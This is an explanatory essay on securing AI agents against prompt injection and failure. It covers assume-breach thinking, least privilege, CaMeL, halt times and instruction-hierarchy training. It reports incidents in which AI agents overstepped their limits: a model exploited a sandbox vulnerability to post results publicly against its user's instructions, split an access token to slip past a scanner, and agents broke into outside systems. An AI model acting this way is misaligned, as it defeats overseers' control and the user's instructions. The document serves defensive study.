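### An older habit of assuming a breach

Computer security experts reached a similar position about networks long before there were AI agents. In December 2010, Fox News reported a speech in which Debora Plunkett of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, commented that this "wasn't exactly a revelation", since good security design already meant assuming breaches would occur.

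The principle is now called "assume breach" and is part of *zero trust*, an approach in which a network checks every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) starts from the premise that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", citing attackers' regular success in getting through perimeter defences. A January 2026 U.S. Department of Defense primer on zero trust still names "assume breach" as a core principle, and ASD's ACSC advises organisations to align their agent controls with zero trust.

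In this tradition, the event is an intruder getting into the network. The NSA describes an attacker who takes over an employee's device or is a malicious employee. On a traditional network, that person can explore, gain further privileges and work towards large stores of data. If the network is instead divided into segments and each user has only the access their role requires (the principle of least privilege), some compromise still occurs but the damage is limited.

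An AI agent that obeys a planted email most resembles the malicious employee. It has a valid account and uses an approved device, so it will pass an identity check. Zero trust's identity checks are good at stopping a stranger with a stolen password but less effective against a tricked agent, so protection depends more on least privilege.

"Assume breach" is a planning assumption, not an estimate of how likely a breach is. A company that believed a breach was certain whatever it did would have no reason to spend anything on keeping intruders out. But the NSA recommends prevention too, including multi-factor authentication, partly because it makes passwords harder to steal.

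### What changes when a model can act

A chatbot can also obey a malicious instruction, but most companies would treat that as a nuisance. Agents differ from chatbots in several ways, some of which make a failure more likely and others more harmful.

Most obviously, an agent acts directly, with no person in between who might notice a mistake. Fogel says in Poireault's report that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, likewise warns that agents can do more harm than other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

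Agents also work for longer. A task may take dozens of steps, each relying on the last, so an early error or a planted instruction can affect every later step. More steps also mean more chances to fail, as the formula for repeated tasks showed.

The agent reads unvetted material as it works. OpenAI says its browser agent may encounter hostile instructions in many places, including emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages, and calls the range "effectively unbounded". Even a company that trains its staff and checks its suppliers cannot check everything that strangers publish.

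A browser agent works inside its user's logged-in accounts and can take many of the same actions as the user, so OpenAI expects that a successful attack could be just as broad, from forwarding a sensitive email to sending money. In August 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on agents after several incidents of unintended activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre wants organisations to count access keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's blast radius. By that measure, even an agent that only manages a calendar has a very large blast radius if it holds a forgotten administrator key.

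Damage is harder to repair when an agent acts quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the NCSC's warning that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. An alarm that gets an employee to the screen in ten minutes is useful against a slow intruder, but an agent could have sent a thousand emails by then. The company therefore needs limits set before a failure, or automatic ones that respond as fast as the agent acts.

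Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in a May 2026 article, *How we contain Claude across products*, that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could theoretically cause keeps growing as models become more capable and people give them more access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier.

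Some invented figures show how the two trends can combine. Suppose better training cuts the share of attacks that succeed against an agent from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. In response, its owner extends its access from systems where a failure could cost €100,000 to systems where it could cost €10 million. The expected loss per attack rises from €100 to €1,000, even though attacks succeed one-tenth as often.

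Anthropic concludes that a firm limit on the damage agents can do often makes them worth deploying, but it sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion. The six agencies, which do not sell agents, are more cautious. They agree about limiting access but would use agents only for low-risk tasks for now.

### The lever a deployer can reach

Another, more practical reason to start with access is that companies usually have more control over it than over the failure rate. A company that rents a model from a developer cannot retrain it. It can choose a different model, write clearer instructions or add a filter, but most of the failure rate depends on decisions made elsewhere. However, the company can usually decide whether the agent can open the payroll folder. Bengio and colleagues observe that deployers in practice control what agents can do, especially with open-source agents that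 run on the deployer's own machines. *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI's advice for developers who use its models, warns that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked even with all the recommended precautions in place, and urges caution about the access they get.

An agent's access is also easier to check than its failure rate. An administrator can look up whether the agent has permission to send external mail, but has to estimate the failure rate from tests, and passing those tests is weak evidence that the agent will withstand next year's attacks. The permission also stays the same when the developer replaces the model with a version that fails differently.

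Limiting access also protects against several causes of harm at once. Anthropic distinguishes harm from careless or malicious users, from models that misbehave unprompted, and from outside attackers. Each needs different preventive work, but an agent cannot leak a password that never enters its environment, whatever the cause. In one internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt. Because the instruction came from the agent's own user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the surrounding environment would have stopped the attack.

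This control is not always available or used. Someone who uses a ready-made browser agent may have little say over its design beyond choosing which accounts to log in to, which leaves both prevention and containment largely to the developer. A company that has the control can also fail to use it, as the organisation with the procurement agent did, because broad access is convenient and narrow access takes work to maintain.

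### Whether this excuses poor models

An obvious objection is that this argument excuses developers too easily. If every agent will eventually fail, a company that sells an unreliable one can blame its customers for giving the agent too much access.

Those who hold this position reply that they want to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of incidents. David C recommends techniques for each. ASD's ACSC recommend training agents on simulated attacks and filtering their inputs, as well as limiting their access. OpenAI compare an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise dishonest customers, but also caps the refunds because some of those customers will still deceive the worker. In most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI know of, training causes the agent to refuse, and a separate check on outgoing information is meant to stop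 the rest.

Anthropic puts designing containment before shaping the model's behaviour, but says that the layers should overlap and that the model's behaviour has to compensate where outside limits are unavailable. For example, an agent that has to email customers cannot have all its outgoing mail blocked.

Weaker prevention causes more leaks even when containment is unchanged. In the earlier example, an agent that obeyed 1 in 100 malicious emails, combined with an independent mail rule, leaked data once per 100,000 malicious emails. With the same rule, an agent that obeyed 1 in 10 would leak data once per 10,000, or ten times as often.

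That answers the objection on engineering grounds but leaves a question about incentives. A developer whose customers bear the losses has less reason to pay for a lower failure rate, and it is convenient for such a developer to say that "prompt injection may never be solved". Bengio and colleagues conclude from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone is not enough. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability for developers. A developer that has not yet applied the available prevention is still above the probability floor, so it cannot use the floor as an excuse.

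## How an agent's possible damage is limited

A company can limit its agent's possible damage in three ways. Permissions and network rules shrink the blast radius, which is the set of systems and data the agent can affect. Rate limits and halt orders reduce the harm the agent does within that radius before someone stops it. Backups and delays improve recoverability, the chance that somebody notices the harm in time and can reverse it.

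Some designs also keep hostile text from triggering an action. They count as prevention because they make an agent failure less likely, but if the central event in the bow-tie diagram is the model accepting a false message as true, they count as containment.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

Under least privilege, an email agent that needs to read one inbox and write replies gets only those two permissions. ASD's ACSC gives two examples of assistants with overly broad permissions: a calendar assistant that can see all meetings instead of only its user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

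One simple rule is to give an agent the same access as the person it works for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies this rule to an assistant that books hotels and restaurants. A user cannot use the assistant to read a colleague's private diary, because the assistant can open only what the user can. But the rule does not help if a hotel hides an instruction in its description, because the assistant has all of the user's access when it reads the instruction.

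Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. One developer interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* gave the example of a confidential sales database and Google Search. If the company has not approved the search engine to receive that data, the agent never uses the two together.

Access can also be limited in time. A credential is a key or token that a program uses to prove its identity. If a thief steals one that lasts a year and the company notices after a month, the thief has had a month of access, compared with an hour at most if the credential expires after an hour. ASD's ACSC recommend using credentials that expire when the job is complete and granting extra rights only for the sub-task that needs them. Short-lived credentials help less against an attacker who controls the agent itself, because the agent keeps receiving new ones.

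The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts. In one of their imagined cases, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool used by a customer-support agent. The agent still relies on its old authorisation, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request and firmly separating the agents could have limited the damage.

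Separate accounts also limit the damage an agent can do. If five agents share a key, anyone who steals it can reach everything any of them can, and the company has to stop all five to shut the thief out. ASD's ACSC recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys, and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. It also recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

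A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run programs without accessing the rest of the machine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an assistant that answers questions about company databases by writing and running Python code. They judge that the sandbox does not make the assistant less useful. However, the assistant still needs the data it is analysing, so a malicious instruction can cause it to include confidential figures in a chart or an answer.

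Network rules determine which outside addresses an agent can contact. OpenAI trains its most advanced models in environments with no internet connection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway, the training job stops automatically.

Rate limits and spending caps allow an action but restrict how much of it an agent can do. They suit jobs that require a dangerous action, such as sending mail or paying bills. But the company has to cap the right quantity. A limit of fifty emails an hour does little to protect the customer database, because one email can hold all of it. A limit on how many customer records the agent can read in a day would protect it better.

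Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting such limits: a sandbox around the program, then restrictions on files, the network, the request rate and the budget. Each layer can limit damage that a layer inside it has let through. They write that the difficulty is finding the tightest limits under which the agent can still do its job.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

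All these limits apply whatever the agent has read. Another approach restricts what that material can influence. The best-known example is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and extends it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in the team's chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

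1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the channel, and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the channel's text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools. It returns a value in a fixed form, in this case an email address.
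4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that a developer has written as ordinary code. The policy examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel giving a false address for Bob and asking for the customer database. The message may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and the program has no step that sends a database, so the attacker can at most get the wrong address into the variable. The email would then go to that address, and the attacker would learn that there is a meeting at 3pm. A policy can prevent this by refusing to send mail to an address that came from an untrusted source.

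The separation of the two models comes from an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison. Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies because separation alone protects only the choice of actions. An attacker could still corrupt the data used in an action the user requested.

In the risk equation, the fixed program lowers the probability that hostile text leads to a harmful attempt, and the policies block some of the remaining attempts. Neither makes the quarantined model less likely to be misled by such text. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted, so it would have turned the harmful prompt in Anthropic's internal exercise into a program, and only a policy on the tools could then have stopped that program.

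### What CaMeL costs, and what has changed since

CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves some tasks unfinished. The privileged model has to write a working program before anyone has looked at the data, which is difficult if the right next step depends on what the data contains.

*AutoDojo* (2026) measured how such defences affect task completion and attack success on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks. With no defence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2 percent of tasks when it was not under attack, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 50.4 percent of the time. Across nine pairings of a model with either CaMeL or another defence, DRIFT, the fixed attacks succeeded at most 6.4 percent of the time, and newly generated attacks at most 4.4 percent. The defended models completed between 26.3 and 66.7 percent of ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed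 28.1 percent, less than half its undefended score.

So a defence of this type can make attacks far less successful, but with some models it can also reduce the useful work done by more than half. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more optimistic, describing CaMeL's loss of useful work on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest" and expecting it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That is plausible, since the privileged model's program is the part most likely to improve. The paper also extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, where one agent may pass an attacker's text to another. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted when it arrives at each agent, so the text cannot change either agent's plan.

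Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness in CaMeL, which checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the agent's plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent is about to disconnect the computer, after it has completed the earlier steps. Their extension converts the plan into a map of its possible paths and checks them all before the first tool call. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

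The early check leaves no half-finished work to undo. It also allows rules that cover the whole task, which CaMeL cannot naturally express, such as "every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed". However, the map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has taken in must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. CaMeL is an example of one of these designs, code-then-execute.

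| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Any request that the list does not cover |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside material | Change the content of a planned action | Choosing the next step from what it finds |
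| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Tasks that do not divide by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the text | Corrupt the values that the reader returns | Plans that depend on the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt data, unless a policy catches it | Tasks that the model cannot program in advance |
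| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first query | Answers that respond to the user's wording |

If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss, a plan-then-execute agent commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can still change the text of that email but cannot add a second recipient.

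Map-reduce limits the damage further. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among a company's files and email them to the accounting department. An ordinary agent might open a malicious file and follow an instruction to send other files to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model processes each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can therefore affect only its own classification. It could be misclassified as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by writing a fake one.

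A fixed plan protects less when the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that plans to use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Hostile text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

Some researchers doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for specific applications instead. This restriction matters little to a company that wants its invoices sorted, but it is a serious loss for one that bought an agent because it could do almost anything.

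### Undoing what the agent has done

A company can also let the agent act in a form that somebody can reverse. The simplest form is a draft. The email agent writes a reply and an employee sends it, so if the reply is bad, the employee only has to delete it. For records and software, the company can use staging, where the agent changes a copy and the change reaches the live system only after a test or a review.

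When an agent has to work on the live system, backups make it more likely that damage can be repaired, but only if the agent cannot alter them. An agent that can delete both a database and its backup can make a reversible mistake permanent, and an attacker would have a strong reason to make it do so. The records that show what happened need the same protection. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete a log before it is carried out.

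Recoverability also depends on noticing a problem in time, and delaying execution makes that more likely. If a bank holds a fraudulent payment for two days before sending it, an employee who spots the fraud the next morning can cancel it. Without the delay, the employee would have to ask the recipient's bank to return the money.

The developers in *The Perils of Agency* used some of these measures. One designed an agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but this developer and another said that not every action is reversible. A third could not always arrange a backup for each tool the agent depended on. None of these measures can undo the leak of a medical history.

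### Speed multiplied by time to stop

For damage that builds up steadily, a rough formula is

$$D \approx r \times (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}})$$

where *r* is the damage per second and the three times are how long it takes to notice the problem, decide to act and bring the agent to a stop. An agent that wrongly alters 50 records a second will alter 90,000 in 30 minutes but only 1,750 in 35 seconds.

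OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the halt time as 35 seconds. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem that warrants stopping the job, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not.

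The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default, so disabling the stop button also stops the models.

However, the 35 seconds covers only the last of the three times. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

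That agent was sending questions to a chatbot. If the agent altering 50 records a second followed the same timetable, it would alter 36,000 before the alert and another 450,000 before anyone stopped it. A halt 35 seconds after the alert would cut the total from 486,000 to 37,750. An even faster halt would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the remaining changes would happen in the 12 minutes before the alert. To reduce the total much further, the company would have to notice the problem sooner or slow the agent down. With a limit of one record a second and the same 35-second halt, the total would be about 755.

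The formula does not suit every kind of harm. An agent can send a whole database in one message, so the loss is complete before any alert. Stopping a model's output does not reverse payments already made, and may not stop a program the agent has already started. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, so a company that uses an OpenAI model to pay its bills still needs its own way to stop the agent, such as cancelling the agent's credentials.

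### Human approval and tired approvers

An approval step can prevent an agent from causing irreversible harm while still letting it propose actions. ASD's ACSC advises that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The weakness of requiring human approval is that people stop reading what they approve. Huang and Zhou describe *approval fatigue*, in which users click "approve" by reflex after too many prompts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Both papers base this on how such systems work, and neither reports measurements of how often reviewers approve harmful requests by mistake, but simple arithmetic makes the problem plausible. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a working day and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful one about every 50 working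 days, and approving every request in between is correct.

Huang and Zhou propose sorting actions by reversibility and potential damage. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person reviews only the rest. If this cuts the 200 requests to 5 and the harmful ones are all among them, 1 in 250 of the requests that reach the reviewer is harmful, and the reviewer has far more time for each. The sorting has to be accurate, because nobody reviews a harmful action that the rules allow.

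Even a careful reviewer can miss a harmful action that is hidden or looks innocent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could make an agent hide stolen data in an email using invisible characters, and that reviewing an email by voice, for example on a smartwatch, is much harder than reading it at a desk. A coding assistant, instead of downloading a malicious package itself, can add a line of code that refers to the package, which the programmer may then download when the code fails to run.

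Long tasks add a further problem, because checks on individual actions can miss a harmful pattern. A reviewer who sees one reasonable payment at a time may never notice that forty of them went to the same new supplier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for long periods. The company paused access after the model took unwanted actions, and restored limited access only after adding monitoring of the whole course of a task and giving users more control. OpenAI concluded that blocking or approving individual actions is no longer enough to track what an agent is trying to do over hours or days.

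### An invoice agent from start to finish

An invented example shows how these measures combine. A company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from an account containing €2 million. Genuine invoices come to about €30,000 a day. Every Friday evening, an accountant compares the week's payments with the company's orders.

Following David C's rule, we assume that an attacker has full control of the agent's tools from Monday morning. We also assume that nobody notices before the accountant's check on Friday, which always finds the fraud. With no limits, the attacker empties the account on Monday, a loss of €2 million.

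The company first adds a list of approved suppliers' bank accounts. The agent can pay only these accounts, and only an employee can edit the list. A stranger can no longer receive any money, but a dishonest supplier on the list, or a criminal who has taken over a supplier's account, can still receive the full €2 million. The list therefore makes theft less likely, because fewer people could profit from it, but does not reduce the worst-case loss.

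The next limit is a cap of €50,000 a day, which is high enough for a busy day. The cap changes how fast the attacker can take the money, which is now €50,000 a day, or €250,000 over five days.

The company then delays every payment by two working days. Monday's payments leave on Wednesday, Tuesday's on Thursday and Wednesday's on Friday. When the accountant finds the fraud on Friday evening, the company cancels the payments from Thursday and Friday, which have not yet left. It loses three days' payments, or €150,000.

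Finally, the company allows the agent to pay a total of €10,000 a day without approval. A manager must approve anything above that, in a banking system that the agent cannot enter. A threshold of €5,000 per payment would not help, because the attacker could make ten payments of just under €5,000 every day. With the daily limit, if the manager rejects every false request, the attacker gets €10,000 a day for three days, or €30,000.

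| Measures in place | Worst case with a weekly check | Worst case with a check every 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Payee list | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| And a daily cap of €50,000 | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |
| And a two-day delay | €150,000 | €900,000 |
| And approval above €10,000 a day | €30,000 | €180,000 |

The last column shows how much the losses depend on how often the accountant checks. When the accountant checks only every 20 working days, each measured loss with the cap in place is at least four times larger, and the delay saves only a tenth of the money. A delay helps little unless somebody looks at the payments while they wait. If the manager approves every payment, the losses in the last row are no lower than those in the row above.

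The measures also differ in value for money. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a dishonest supplier on the list mounts such an attack. With a weekly check, the cap reduces the expected loss from €40,000 a year to €5,000 and costs almost nothing to set up. The delay saves another €2,000 a year but makes payments slightly later. The approval step saves at most €2,400 a year. If it takes a manager 20 minutes on each of 250 working days, at €30 an hour, it costs €2,500, so it does not quite pay for itself on average losses alone.

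The daily cap accounts for most of the reduction in possible damage, but the company might still want the approval step, because a manager can also catch the agent's honest mistakes or because a loss of €150,000 would be hard to survive.

### What containment costs in usefulness

The invoice agent lost little of its usefulness because its job was narrow and easy to describe, but other agents lose more. *The Perils of Agency* reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of their own agents. Its main finding is that the developers often made agents safer by making them less like agents.

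Fifteen of the 35 reduced their agents' ability to adapt, for instance by fixing the available actions or the form of the answers. One replaced a flexible agent with a "predefined workflow". Eight restricted which tools agents could use or how they could use them, seven had people confirm or revise the agent's actions, and five gave their agents easier goals. Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance, and one said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

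More of them (22) mentioned the engineering work involved. Developers have to write rules for each tool, keep them consistent with the rest of the system and update them as new attacks appear. Six said the extra checks made their agents more expensive to run.

These numbers are counts of developers who raised a subject, so they do not measure how much usefulness each agent lost. All 35 developers worked for one company and had experience addressing risks, which may make them more cautious than most. The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of drawbacks arise than of how large they are.

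OpenAI put the computing power needed for its new safety monitoring at 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In August 2026, the company moved its Astra models into higher-security environments after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

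OpenAI therefore kept its computers in use, but for different models. Similarly, if the approved agent in an ordinary company becomes too slow or too limited, employees may move their work to one with fewer restrictions. The company's total risk could then fall by less than one would expect from the limits on the first agent.

Containment can also make an agent more useful by letting it work with less supervision. Huang and Zhou argue that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, can have a fully automatic mode because a sandbox limits the damage the agent can do. A programmer can then review the finished code instead of approving each command.

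## The case for making failures rarer

A coding agent can work unsupervised in a sandbox because much of a programmer's work can be done inside one. Other jobs are harder to confine this way. Advocates of prevention therefore want the main effort to go into the model itself, so that the agent seldom makes a harmful mistake, obeys an attacker or pursues a goal nobody gave it, whatever it has access to at the time.

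Few advocates of prevention reject limits altogether. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names three safeguards: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to limit what a system can reach. The disagreement is over which of these to rely on most as models improve.

### What an agent loses with its access

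An agent that handles complaints for an online shop has to read order histories, write to customers and issue refunds. An attacker could misuse each of these powers, but they are also why the shop wanted the agent.

In an invented example, the agent saves the shop €200,000 a year and has a 2 percent yearly chance of a failure costing €2 million, an expected loss of €40,000 a year. Tight limits that cut the loss by nine-tenths save €36,000 a year on average, but if they also stop the agent from doing half its work, the shop loses €100,000 a year in savings. A better model that halves the chance of failure saves only €20,000 a year, but the agent can still do all its work.

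On these averages, the limits are worth having only if they reduce the agent's usefulness by less than 18 percent. Some limits, like the daily cap on the invoice agent, easily meet that condition, and a shop that could not survive a €2 million loss might accept a larger reduction. The case for making failures rarer is strongest for agents with broad jobs, where nobody can list the necessary actions in advance.

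### One improvement, many users

Each company has to build and maintain its own limits, but a developer can train a model once and improve it for every customer, including those who never set any limits. If 10,000 shops each face the same expected loss of €40,000 a year, training that removes a tenth of the failures saves them €40 million a year in total.

The effects of training also stay with a model wherever it runs, while an outside safeguard works only where somebody has switched it on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not extended its customers' safeguards to that environment. It also had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but did not run them on those tests.

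However, a shared model also spreads its weaknesses. A message that fools the agent in one shop may fool it in all 10,000, which makes the model a common cause of failure.

### When the agent looks for the gap

Engineers can test a limit only against the agents they have. One example is the long-running model to which OpenAI paused internal access. Its user had told it to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to submit results to the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted the results publicly.

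A scanner blocked one of the same model's actions because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked.

Suppose a company's agents encounter a restriction 10,000 times a year, try to get around it 1 percent of the time, and succeed in 1 percent of those attempts, resulting in one escape a year. If the next model is ten times better at finding gaps in the sandbox, there will be ten escapes a year unless engineers improve the sandbox or the model tries one-tenth as often. Engineers may have to improve the sandbox again each time models become more capable. They wouldn't have to if models didn't try to escape, although nobody has shown that training can keep attempts rare as models improve.

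*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying it is "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, gives Booth a different diagnosis. The agents in the Hugging Face incident could connect to a service for downloading software, so their environment was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Khlaaf is right that the escape from an unsealed sandbox doesn't show that a sealed one would fail. But an agent that handles complaints could not reply to customers from a sealed environment.

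### Harm through permitted actions

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't ensure that what it says is true. An agent that can only answer questions may still tell a nurse the wrong dose or assure a finance director that a supplier's fraudulent new bank details are genuine. Access rules won't stop the nurse from giving the drug or the director from making the payment, because both are authorized to do so.

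Checking every dose against a second source would contain some of this harm, but people often consult an agent because they don't have another source to hand. Better answers reduce the harm directly. So does training a model to be honest about its limitations, which OpenAI includes in its alignment work, because people are less likely to act on a wrong answer if it is marked as uncertain.

### Ranking instructions by source

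When an attack arrives by email, the chance that the agent fails is the chance that the hostile text reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model then follows the instructions in it. Most robustness training aims to lower the second factor.

Wallace and colleagues proposed one such method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which attributes prompt injection partly to models giving a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. Their method trains a model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI currently ranks the model provider's rules first (system), followed by those of the business that built the application (developer), the user's requests (user) and, last, anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email (tool).

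Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. The set $B_0$ contains every possible response, and $C_i$ contains those that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, starting with the most trusted:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer of an email agent forbids it to send customer records outside the company. This rule limits the responses the agent may give, and the user's request for a summary of the day's mail limits them further. If an attacker has planted an email demanding the customer database, none of the remaining responses satisfies that demand, so the agent should ignore it.

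The rule resolves conflicts, but some planted instructions do not conflict with anything. If an email asks the agent to put a certain invoice at the top of its summary, the rule lets the agent comply when read literally. A developer could forbid the agent from following any instruction in an email, but an agent that handles complaints has to act on some customer requests.

### Training against an attacker

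Guo and colleagues teach the ranking by having one model attack another. The defending model gets a simple high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model without safety guardrails writes a lower-priority message meant to make the defender break the rule, then tests and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. A short program checks the defender's responses to the final message, and training rewards those that keep the rule. The attacking model is not trained, but its messages become harder to resist because it tests them on an improving defender.

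OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes some pitfalls of this kind of training. The defender may break a complicated rule because it misunderstood the rule, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. If another model grades the answers, that model can make mistakes. The defender can also score well by refusing everything, so Guo and colleagues include tasks in which refusal counts as failure, for instance when the defender receives a password with a note that it is not confidential.

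Training raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 63.8 to 88.2 percent when people adapted their attacks to its responses. This removed about two-thirds of the failures. Training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent.

Some of the remaining failures are more serious than others. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of trust and treats violations of the highest-level rules as the most severe. Severity matters because a model that breaks fewer formatting rules but just as many safety rules has a lower failure rate but almost the same expected loss.

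### Screening inputs and actions

A classifier here is a program that sorts what it receives into harmless and suspicious. An input classifier can keep a hostile email from reaching the agent, which lowers the first factor in the chance of failure. An action classifier checks what the agent is trying to do. The agent has already failed by then, so this check can stop the harm but does not make failures rarer.

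OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the example of "auto-review", in which a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user.

Screening is hard when attacks are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real detections. Suppose 1 email in 10,000 is hostile, and a classifier flags 99 percent of hostile emails and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million emails, it flags 99 hostile ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A slower second classifier can then check only the flagged emails. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first classifier's, about 98 hostile emails and 100 harmless ones remain flagged. The second check removes 99 percent of the false alarms but misses about one more hostile email.

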